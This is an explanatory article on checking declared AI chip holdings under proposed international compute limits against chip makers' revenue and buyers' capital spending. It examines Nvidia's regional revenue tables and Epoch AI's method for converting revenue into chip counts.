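# Can company accounts reveal missing AI chips? Checking chip sales and data-centre spending against declared holdings

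## What does it mean to check company accounts against declared chip holdings?

Checking company accounts against declared chip holdings tests whether the owners of AI chips have reported all their chips. Chip makers publish their revenue from chip sales, and large buyers publish their spending on data centres. An outsider can use these figures to estimate how many chips exist and roughly who bought them. If owners declare far fewer chips than the makers sold, the difference has to be explained.

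An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Google and Amazon design their own (the TPU and Trainium), and AMD and China's Huawei sell competing products. Because these chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, multiplies the number of chips by the ratio of their peak speed to the H100's in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. The measure covers only rated speed, so two clusters with the same H100e can perform quite differently in practice.

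### Why a limit needs declarations

International limits on stockpiles of AI chips are so far only proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. Anyone with a set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to declare it and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would also cover organisations much smaller than the big technology companies. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), starts similarly,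 with the two countries each declaring their computing capacity and inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres.

Declarations come first because inspectors can only watch chips they know about. New chips are easier to track, since few factories make them and inspectors could follow each one from the production line, but millions of chips have already left those factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most of these to come under control through declarations when a state joins an agreement, leaving inspectors to find any that the owners left out. Owners may also object less to declaring their chips than to declaring how they use them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a declaration of use would contain a laboratory's core secrets, its model weights and algorithms, while a declaration of ownership is much less useful to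 a competitor.

An undeclared reserve of chips matters because its owner could break the training limit quickly. The figures in the draft treaty imply about 10^15 useful operations per second for one H100, so N hidden H100e would reach the limit in about 10^9/N seconds. For 100,000 H100e, that is under three hours. A reserve of 1,000 would need just under 12 days, 100 would need almost four months, and 16 would need two years, which suggests why the draft sets its threshold at 16. A looser limit would lengthen these times in proportion. At 10^26 operations, 100,000 H100e would need about 12 days, which is still not much warning. These times assume that the chips are already installed, powered and wired together, which chips stored in a warehouse would not be.

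Gan raises a related worry with a model of two rival powers. In the model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused, but only 4.4 months if the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader. The model doesn't include a hidden stockpile, and its numbers describe a scenario, not real countries. Still, undeclared chips would add to a follower's capacity and so shorten the time it needs to catch up.

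### The balance

Every chip sold since some agreed start date must now be somewhere. In words:

chips sold = chips declared + chips in inventory + chips in transit + chips retired or destroyed + unexplained difference

In symbols, S = D + I + T + R + U. The numbers below are invented to show how the sum works.

| Term | Symbol | Invented number |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold since the start date | S | 1,000,000 |
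| Chips that owners declare | D | 900,000 |
| Inventory of vendors and server makers | I | 40,000 |
| Chips in transit | T | 15,000 |
| Chips retired or destroyed | R | 20,000 |
| Unexplained difference | U | 25,000 |

The unexplained difference is sales minus the other terms: 1,000,000 − 900,000 − 40,000 − 15,000 − 20,000 = 25,000. If those were all H100s in one owner's hands, that owner could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 11 hours. But the calculation alone is no evidence that this is the case. A clerk may have left out a warehouse, an owner may have scrapped broken chips without logging them, or smugglers may have diverted some to a buyer or country that export rules forbid. The estimate of chips sold may also be 3% too high, which would eliminate the difference. A small difference doesn't prove honesty either, since an owner can hide working chips by reporting them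 as destroyed.

A chip maker books a sale when it delivers, so if S comes from revenue, it already excludes the chip maker's unsold stock. That stock belongs in I only if S counts chips manufactured. Stock at a server maker always belongs in I, because the server maker has already bought it. The same start date has to apply to both sides of the comparison, so chips bought before it have to come out of D. Otherwise, an owner could use old chips to cover for missing new ones.

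The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors compare the uranium or plutonium that enters a plant with what they can find there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens this practice to a registry that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Checks based on company accounts lose that advantage, because the accounts record money rather than individual chips.

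No owner yet declares holdings under such a rule, so D is still blank. The nearest substitute is an estimate of who owns which chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's data, that of 20.2 million chips worldwide, 15.7 million trace to a particular company and 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group. (Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the figures look like H100e, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e and calls that roughly a quarter of the world total.) The remaining 3.36 million are held by a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown owners, and should not be treated as missing. Epoch AI gets its ownership figures by dividing its own estimate of sales among buyers, so ownership and sales agree by construction, and the 15.7 million can't be treated as checked. Comparing sales with owners'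 declarations is worth doing because the declarations would be separate evidence.

### One chip and the records it leaves

Nvidia designs its GPUs, but a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures them. For almost all advanced chips, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. These firms' production records would give the best count of chips anywhere in the supply chain, but they are confidential, so the public has the firms' revenue figures instead.

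Nvidia then sells the GPU. The purchase order and invoice are private, but Nvidia publishes its total quarterly revenue and the value of its inventory, which was $19.8 billion in the finance chief's commentary of November 2025, as reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. The inventory figure doesn't show how many finished chips Nvidia holds.

The firm that buys a chip from Nvidia is often not the firm that will run it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some end customers buy from Nvidia itself, some buy from server makers such as Supermicro, Dell or Lenovo, which build the chips into servers, and some buy through distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. Firms that buy from the chip maker are called direct customers, and those that get chips through them are called indirect customers. Nvidia counts a GPU as sold when it reaches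 the direct customer, so its revenue includes chips that are still on a server maker's factory floor and not yet in use. The server maker's purchase and assembly records are private. If it is publicly traded, it publishes its revenue, but in money rather than numbers of chips.

The finished server ships with an air waybill if it goes by air or a bill of lading if it goes by sea. Both describe the goods and the parties, and the firms and their carriers keep them private. If the server leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight agent must also file the shipment's details electronically. Export-control officials, customs and the Census Bureau can read those filings, but the public cannot.

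The buyer records the server in its books as a long-lived asset. The server's price counts towards capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as buildings, power equipment and servers. A listed company publishes its total capex but keeps its asset register, the list of what it bought, private.

At the data centre, staff sign a receiving report and add the server to an inventory log, ideally with serial numbers. This log links a particular chip to a particular place, but it is also private, and even the American government mostly lacks it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the licence applications and export filings the government holds show what exporters have shipped over time, not what is on site today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Certain data centres with a special export approval are an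 exception and must keep logs and report twice a year.

### Owning, hosting and using

A chip's owner, host and user can be three different parties. The owner has bought the chip, the host runs the building where it sits, and the user runs programs on it, usually renting it. A count of chips has to use the same one of these roles throughout. If owners, hosts and users all reported the same GPU, it would be counted three times, and the surplus could hide chips that nobody reported. Here, "declared holdings" means the chips that owners report.

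Most sizeable owners of AI chips are cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading AI developers, own very little of the computing capacity they use. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Either developer could therefore honestly declare holdings close to zero while training some of the largest models in the world. A cap on training would bind the developer, but a cap on holdings would instead bind the companies it rents from.

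The same chips can be rented out more than once. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers. Some data centres are owned jointly by a technology company and outside investors, through a joint venture or a company created to hold that one project, so an agreement would have to settle which partner declares the chips. Renting also complicates national totals. Epoch AI's figure for China, just over 5% of world capacity at the end of 2025, excludes everything that Chinese companies rent from clouds abroad.

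### Two records made for investors

An agreement could give inspectors the private records. Scher and colleagues propose that chip makers, server makers and distributors hand over several years of sales records, so that authorities can compare them with the declarations. They argue that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Until such an agreement exists, a rival government or an outside researcher has to work mainly from two public records, the revenue of chip makers and the capital spending of buyers. The first can be used to estimate S, and the second offers a rough test of what each company declares.

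Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. (Nvidia calls this the third quarter of fiscal 2027 because its fiscal year ends in late January.) A summary of the filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), divides the data-centre figure into $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. The headline figures give little more detail than this about who owns the chips.

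Companies prepare both records for investors, who want to know whether a firm is earning money and what it has committed to spend. An inspector needs to know how many chips of each model were sold in a quarter and which buildings they ended up in, but investors have little reason to care about these details. The records also depend on each company's own bookkeeping. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The focus of the investigation is unclear, and, as Estrada (2026) cautions in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe*, an investigation does not necessarily mean that anyone did wrong.

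Nvidia's revenue includes all its sales, but only some of the buyers publish accounts. A defence ministry or a privately held firm that buys servers through a reseller adds to the sales total, but there may be no public figure for its capital spending.

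## What do chip makers' regional revenue figures show, and how does billing location distort them?

A limit would bind states as well as companies, so inspectors would want to know how many chips each country has received. Nvidia, AMD and their suppliers each publish a table that divides revenue by country or region, and inspectors could compare the China line in Nvidia's table with China's declaration. But a company could assign a sale to a country by the invoice address, the delivery address, or the head office of either the direct customer or the end customer. For a single server, these can be in four different countries, and the server may run in a fifth.

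### What American accounting rules require

The Financial Accounting Standards Board's ASC 280, *Segment Reporting*, requires listed American companies to publish their revenue from their home country and their total revenue from foreign countries. They must list a foreign country separately if revenue from it is material, but the standard sets no percentage threshold for materiality. Companies choose the basis on which they assign revenue to countries and must disclose it, but the standard doesn't require them to find out where their products ended up.

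A related rule requires a company to disclose how much it earned from any customer that brings in at least 10% of revenue, but the company can withhold the customer's name. Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, or about $78 billion in total.

The country table also mixes products. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 total of $215.9 billion included $22.2 billion from outside the data centre, mostly gaming cards, and $31.4 billion from networking equipment. Nvidia publishes revenue by product and by country, but not by product within each country, so outsiders cannot get its AI chip revenue from any one country from these figures.

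### The invoices that went to Singapore

Until mid-2025, Nvidia assigned revenue by billing location, the address on the invoice. On that basis Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, was its second-largest market. In the quarter ended 27 October 2024, Nvidia billed $7.7 billion there, or 22% of its revenue, up from $2.7 billion a year earlier. That quarter it billed less to China and to Taiwan than to Singapore. Singapore billings totalled $23.7 billion (18% of revenue) in fiscal 2025. Running totals in Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* (2026) show $33.2 billion for the twelve months to July 2025, about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue.

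Nvidia's report for October 2024 noted that most of the shipments behind its Singapore revenue went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore itself were insignificant. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report for fiscal 2025, put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of total revenue and explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing. A multinational company can have one regional office pay for equipment that goes to data centres in several countries.

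Singapore's government gave a similar account. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Even on Nvidia's looser figure, deliveries were worth less than $2.6 billion in fiscal 2025, so at least $21 billion of the $23.7 billion must have come from goods shipped elsewhere.

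Neither statement identifies the countries that received them. In August 2025 Nvidia said that over 99% of the data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter was for customers based in the United States. That would rule out the suspicion that the money came mainly from Chinese buyers, but outsiders can't check how Nvidia classifies its customers. The figure also doesn't show where the chips are, since an American cloud company may install them in Ohio, Ireland or Malaysia.

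A much larger Singapore figure appeared in November 2026. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, puts the external revenue of Nvidia's Singapore business at $104 billion in 2025, up 72%. That growth rate implies about $60 billion the year before, far above the $23.7 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025. The most likely reason for the difference is that the larger figure counts sales *by* a Singapore subsidiary to customers anywhere, while the old table counted sales *to* billing addresses in Singapore. If so, the larger figure reflects how Nvidia organises its own companies and has even less to do with where chips are.

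### One year counted two ways

Nvidia stopped reporting revenue by billing location in November 2025, in its report for the third quarter of fiscal 2026. It now assigns each sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and it no longer lists Singapore separately. Nvidia also recalculated earlier years, so figures for fiscal 2025 are available by both methods. In the table below, the billing figures come from Stock Analysis and the headquarters figures from Nvidia's February 2026 annual report. The American billing figure is the total minus the figures for the other countries.

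| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By billing location | By customer's headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| Singapore and all others | 31.6 | 4.4 | −27.2 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

Total revenue is the same on either basis, so an estimate of all the chips Nvidia has sold worldwide doesn't change. But estimates for single countries depend on which basis is used. Revenue attributed to China is 46% higher on the new basis, although no chips have moved.

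Singapore and the smaller countries lost $27.2 billion, and the other three lines gained it. Nvidia's account of American companies paying through Singapore fits the largest gain, that of the United States. But that gain was only $16.2 billion, and it should have been closer to $23.7 billion if nearly all the Singapore revenue was for American customers. The gap may be partly because the 99% figure covers a later quarter and leaves out gaming and networking. That figure also presumably describes the end customer, while the new table goes by the direct customer. When a Taiwanese server maker is invoiced in Singapore for machines that an American cloud company has ordered, the new table moves the revenue to Taiwan. The table also shows only net changes. Some revenue that Nvidia used to bill inside the United States may have moved to Taiwan or China, which would hide part of what the United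 States gained from Singapore.

The China gain means that at least $7.9 billion of fiscal 2025 revenue came from customers headquartered in China whom Nvidia billed elsewhere. The change adds sales to the China line only if they were made to such customers, and it removes sales to customers headquartered abroad but billed in China. If it removed any, the true amount is larger than $7.9 billion.

That gap was growing, making billing location a worse guide to Chinese buyers every year. It was $2.0 billion in fiscal 2024, or 16% of China revenue by headquarters, and rose to 32% in fiscal 2025. For the first half of fiscal 2026, combining Stock Analysis' running totals with Nvidia's quarterly figures gives about $8.3 billion by billing location and $13.6 billion by headquarters, a gap of 39%.

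In one sentence of a footnote in its annual report, Nvidia says it made the change because it believes headquarters give a better picture of where its revenue comes from. Critics found this explanation inadequate. In November 2026, while Nvidia's dealings with the Singapore company Megaspeed were under scrutiny, a dispute began over whether Nvidia had explained the change at the time (News Made Clear, *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia’s revenue table without explanation?*, 2026). An audit expert quoted in Rogelberg's *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (2026) called the timing "curious". The Securities and Exchange Commission's inquiry into Nvidia reportedly includes whether its disclosures misled investors (IANS, *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures*, 2026).

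The figures give the suspicion only limited support. A company trying to play down its Chinese business would be unlikely to choose a basis that adds $7.9 billion to it, and Nvidia also recalculated earlier years, which made the comparison above possible. But the change ended the Singapore series just when outsiders had most reason to follow it, and Nvidia did not publish figures on both bases, though it could have.

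### What the Taiwan line hides

Headquarters are a better guide than invoices to who buys from Nvidia. They are still a poor guide to who ends up with the chips, because so many of the buyers are server makers. Since the change, Nvidia's table looks like this:

| Revenue by customer's headquarters, $ billion | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | First half of fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
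| United States | 31.5 | 77.5 | 149.6 | 123.8 |
| Taiwan | 14.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 39.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 12.3 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 12.4 |
| Other | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Total | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 177.8 |

Foxconn and other Taiwanese firms assemble servers for customers all over the world. In a footnote to the fiscal 2026 table, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. If all $42.3 billion had been data-centre revenue, the remaining 24%, attributable to end customers based elsewhere, would be about $10.2 billion.

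This is an upper bound, since Taiwanese firms such as Asus and MSI also buy Nvidia chips for gaming cards, and the 76% does not apply to those. If gaming made up $8 billion of the Taiwan line (an invented figure), the remainder would be 24% of $34.3 billion, or $8.2 billion. Either sum includes sales to end customers in Taiwan itself, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and South-East Asia, as well as any in China, so neither measures diversion. Both also rest on Nvidia's own estimate, and Nvidia may depend on its server makers to say whom they are building for.

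The 76% figure doesn't show where the machines are either, because the footnote gives only where the end customers are based. A server that an American company runs in Johor counts towards the 76%.

Nvidia provides no such footnote for the American line, which is three and a half times as large. Dell and Supermicro are headquartered in the United States and sell servers abroad. When either company buys a GPU and ships it in a server to a reseller in South-East Asia, Nvidia reports an American sale. Anyone looking for diverted chips in these accounts would have to consider the American line first because most of the money is there, but Nvidia discloses the least about it.

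Regional revenue can shift sharply for reasons that have little to do with where computing capacity is going, as Nvidia's 2026 figures show. Nvidia (2026) reported $27.0 billion in revenue for Taiwan in the quarter ended 26 July 2026, up from $12.0 billion the quarter before (calculated by subtraction from the half-year total). Over the same period, US revenue fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion, even though Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, most of them American, rose by $5.7 billion. A likely explanation is that some large cloud companies began buying more of their chips through Taiwanese server makers and fewer directly. Anyone who read the regional figures as showing where the chips went would conclude that Taiwan had more than doubled its purchases in a quarter while the United States cut back.

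The report for July 2026 has no estimate under its country table of where the Taiwanese buyers' end customers are. Revenue from those buyers keeps growing. It reached $30.3 billion in the quarter ended 25 October 2026, more than 25% of all revenue, according to a Taipei Times article cited in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). If the 24% share still held, up to $7.3 billion of those sales would be for end customers outside the United States and Europe. But the buyers have changed their routes so quickly that there is no particular reason to think it does.

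Nvidia missed the deadline for its 10-Q, the full quarterly report for October, which would be the natural place to look. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the company told the regulator it had found material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting and planned to file within the five-day extension. The board's investigation now also covers possible breaches of export rules. Separately, Nvidia is re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with American rules and whether they affect its accounts. Nvidia says the weaknesses did not cause any misstatement in its past accounts, according to Second Order by TKN. If that is right, the totals in the tables above stand. A finding that some Taiwan shipments broke the export rules wouldn't by itself change the number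 of chips sold.

### How to read the China line

Customers with headquarters in China brought Nvidia $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. This looks strange because sales of the H20, the data-centre chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China, almost stopped after the United States began to require a licence for it in April 2025. By the time of its October 2025 report, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the licences it had received, according to Game Industry Library (2025), and had taken a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Nvidia's finance chief described H20 sales that quarter as "insignificant".

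Timing partly explains Nvidia's China revenue for fiscal 2026. The year began in late January 2025, so it includes a little over ten weeks of H20 sales before the licence requirement. Nvidia put those sales at $4.6 billion. By subtraction, China revenue was about $9.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025. It fell to $4.0 billion in the next quarter and totalled $6.0 billion in the second half of the year. Without those H20 sales, the annual figure is still about $15 billion.

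Several ordinary kinds of business could account for the $15 billion. Gaming is the most obvious. China is a large market for gaming cards, and Chinese firms also make cards for sale in other countries. The table assigns both to China. Chinese carmakers and workstation makers buy Nvidia chips too. But Nvidia's revenue from outside the data centre was $22.2 billion worldwide in fiscal 2026, so these products could explain the whole $15 billion only if Chinese-headquartered firms bought about two-thirds of the world total. That share seems high, because Taiwan's card makers buy these chips too, but the accounts don't rule it out.

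The quarter ended July 2026 is harder to explain this way. The China line had risen again to $7.9 billion. By then the United States had licensed sales of the H200, a faster chip than the H20, to some Chinese customers, but China's government restricted the purchases. Nvidia put its licensed shipments at less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, so at least $7.0 billion must have come from something else. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from all products outside the data centre, which it now reports as "edge computing", was $7.2 billion. Chinese-headquartered firms would have had to buy about 97% of those products to account for the $7.0 billion, which is not believable. Some of the China line, quite possibly several billion dollars, was therefore almost certainly data-centre equipment other than the licensed H200s.

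That need not mean restricted chips are in China. Networking equipment is one possible explanation. Chinese server makers are another, since a firm with its head office in Beijing or Hong Kong can buy GPUs, build servers and sell them to a customer in Europe, and the table will still list the GPU sale under China. Chinese companies also build data centres in other countries. Some of these sales would need an American licence, depending on the chip, the buyer and the destination, none of which the table shows. How much each explanation contributes is unknown.

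Diverted chips also may not appear in Nvidia's China line at all. Someone who wants to get forbidden chips into China is unlikely to order them from Nvidia through a company with a Chinese head office. A better route is a front company elsewhere that buys from a server maker or a reseller, and Nvidia would then record the sale under the server maker's country. A rise in the China line mostly reflects sales to customers that Nvidia already knows are Chinese, so the size of the line isn't evidence for or against diversion.

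Nvidia sometimes publishes figures for shipments to China, which differ from the China line in the table. The China line classifies revenue by buyer, so it could stay at several billion dollars a quarter even if no AI chips went to China. The shipment figures are therefore better to compare with what owners in China declare. In the quarter ended October 2026, Nvidia shipped China $2.4 billion of data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company has since stopped these shipments and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

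### The same sale in other companies' tables

Other firms in the supply chain publish country or regional tables too, and one might hope to fill Nvidia's gaps from theirs. They use different bases:

| Company | What it sells | How it assigns revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, until July 2025 | GPUs and networking | Customer's billing location |
| Nvidia, since October 2025 | GPUs and networking | Direct customer's headquarters |
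| AMD | GPUs and other processors | Customer's billing location |
| Broadcom | Custom AI chips, including work on Google's TPUs, and networking | Delivery location that the customer specifies |
| Supermicro | Servers | Country to which it ships the product |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | Mainly customer's headquarters |

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker buys Nvidia GPUs through a subsidiary in Singapore, builds them into servers for an American cloud company and ships them to a data centre in Malaysia. TSMC, which made the chips, would record its sale to Nvidia under the United States, because Nvidia is headquartered there. Nvidia would once have recorded its own sale under Singapore but would now record it under Taiwan. AMD would still record such a sale under Singapore. Broadcom would record its sale of networking chips for the same servers under the location of the assembly plant, perhaps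 Mexico. Malaysia would appear only in the server maker's accounts, and only if it reported revenue as Supermicro does.

Adding these tables together would count the same hardware several times in different countries. Subtracting one from another doesn't work either, because each firm's revenue includes its own margin and parts that the others never sold.

Supermicro's basis is the best of the six for locating chips, and an American rule of 19 November 2026 has made it more relevant. As Second Order by TKN describes it, the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Whether such a rule covers a sale depends first on the destination, which Nvidia's table leaves out. Supermicro's figures could in principle show where some of the chips in Nvidia's American revenue went. But its sales include memory, casings and servers without AI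 chips, and it records only the first destination. It would count servers shipped to a freight company's warehouse in Singapore as Singapore sales, wherever they went next.

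## How is revenue turned into a number of chips?

Nvidia's country tables are a poor guide to where chips are, but its worldwide revenue doesn't depend on how it assigns sales to countries. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives a first estimate of S, the number of chips sold. However, Nvidia doesn't regularly publish its prices or its sales of each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation estimates both. Its code is public, so a government that disagrees with an assumption can change it and rerun the calculation.

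### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI does this sum for each model of chip in each quarter:

chips = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price

Compute revenue is the part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that comes from processors rather than networking equipment such as cables and switches. It excludes gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. In recent years it has been 80–85% of the data-centre total, reaching $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

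In 2024, about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue came from software and from renting out cloud capacity. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99% of compute revenue, so an error in this share would change the chip count by only a few per cent.

Dividing the hardware revenue among chip models is harder. Nvidia gives no consistent breakdown, so Epoch AI estimates one from what Nvidia tells investors each quarter. For example, Nvidia reported that Blackwell, the generation that replaced Hopper (the H100 and its relatives), brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. That was about a third of data-centre revenue. One quarter later, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Where Nvidia has said less, Epoch AI simplifies by counting the H200 together with the H100 and setting sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, to zero, although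 one analyst forecast that L40 sales would reach $2–3 billion in 2023.

Mistakes in this step can distort the number of chips and their computing capacity in opposite directions. A billion dollars buys about 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or about 83,000 H20s at $12,000. But an H20 has only 0.15 H100e of capacity, so 83,000 H20s provide about 12,500 H100e. Anyone who mistook H20 revenue for H100 revenue would count about half the chips Nvidia sold and more than three times their capacity.

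### What a chip costs

The formula needs the average amount of compute revenue that Nvidia gets per chip, after discounts. Epoch AI builds its ranges from press reports, analysts' estimates and a few remarks by Nvidia:

| Chip | Period | Assumed price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
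| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H800 (for China) | until October 2023 | $25,000–35,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The best price evidence is for the H100. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in late 2025 that the company had received $100 billion in revenue from 4 million Hopper chips outside China, an average of $25,000 each. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts generally put the H100's price between $25,000 and $40,000, while SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gave a range of $20,000 to $23,000 that September.

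Some of this disagreement may come from whether the price covers only the chips or a whole server. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Some of that extra money counts as compute revenue when Nvidia sells the whole server, but most of it goes to Dell or Supermicro when they build it. A 2023 article estimated that complete servers brought in only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the effect on the average should be modest. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for it.

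Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia's customers mostly install these chips in racks of 72, called NVL72, which also contain ordinary processors and networking equipment. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per Blackwell chip, while the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue, and part may go to other suppliers. After allowing for both, Epoch AI estimates $35,000–40,000 per chip, then widens the range at both ends, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

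Estimating the price from production costs gives a lower figure. A B200, the Blackwell chip inside the GB200, costs about $6,400 to make. If Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is 75–80%, it would charge $25,600–32,000. Epoch AI gives this estimate less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on that particular chip.

### One year worked through

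Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026 was $162.4 billion. Suppose that all of it came from GB200s:

$162.4 billion ÷ $42,000 = 3.9 million chips

$162.4 billion ÷ $33,000 = 4.9 million chips

The price range alone makes the estimate uncertain by a million chips. Accounting for the real mix of products would also change it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s early in that year, or about 400,000 chips at about $11,400 each. The shortcut converts that revenue into only 110,000 to 140,000 chips. It overcounts GB300s, because they are more expensive than GB200s. If the whole $162.4 billion had come from GB300s, the result would be 3.3 to 4.3 million chips.

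Epoch AI handles these uncertainties together with a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a price, a hardware share and a revenue split at random from their ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the range containing the central 90% of results is the interval. For the third quarter of 2024, the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data gives an estimate of 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

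The four quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s. The uncertainty in this total depends on whether the errors in different quarters are related. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, and the interval for the year would be roughly 2.5 to 2.9 million. If Epoch AI's price were wrong by the same proportion all year, the errors would not cancel, and the interval would be 2.3 to 3.1 million. The wider interval is probably closer to the truth, because the prices for all four quarters come from the same few reports.

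### The one public test

Huang's statement also provides the only direct test of the Nvidia model, because it gave numbers of chips. It covered shipments outside China through October 2025:

| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

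The combined total is close, but partly by luck, because the model has too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells.

Huang actually said 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but small print on his slide explained that Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and each Blackwell chip has two of them in one package, so Epoch AI halves the figure. On Nvidia's count, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips contains 144 GPUs. Nvidia also sells a "superchip" that combines two Blackwell chips with an ordinary processor, so the same hardware could be declared as one superchip, two chips or four dies. A treaty would have to define the unit. Otherwise, an owner who declared superchips to an inspector who was counting chips would seem to have hidden half of them.

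Rounding is unlikely to explain the Blackwell shortfall. If the true figure were about 2.5 million chips, that would be 5 million dies, but Huang said 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which could account for some of the difference. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8 billion, which would pay for a little over 200,000 Blackwells, not quite half of the 460,000 missing from the model. Epoch AI may also have set its Blackwell prices too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions than the model assumes. An average price about 15% lower would close the gap without moving any revenue from Hopper to Blackwell.

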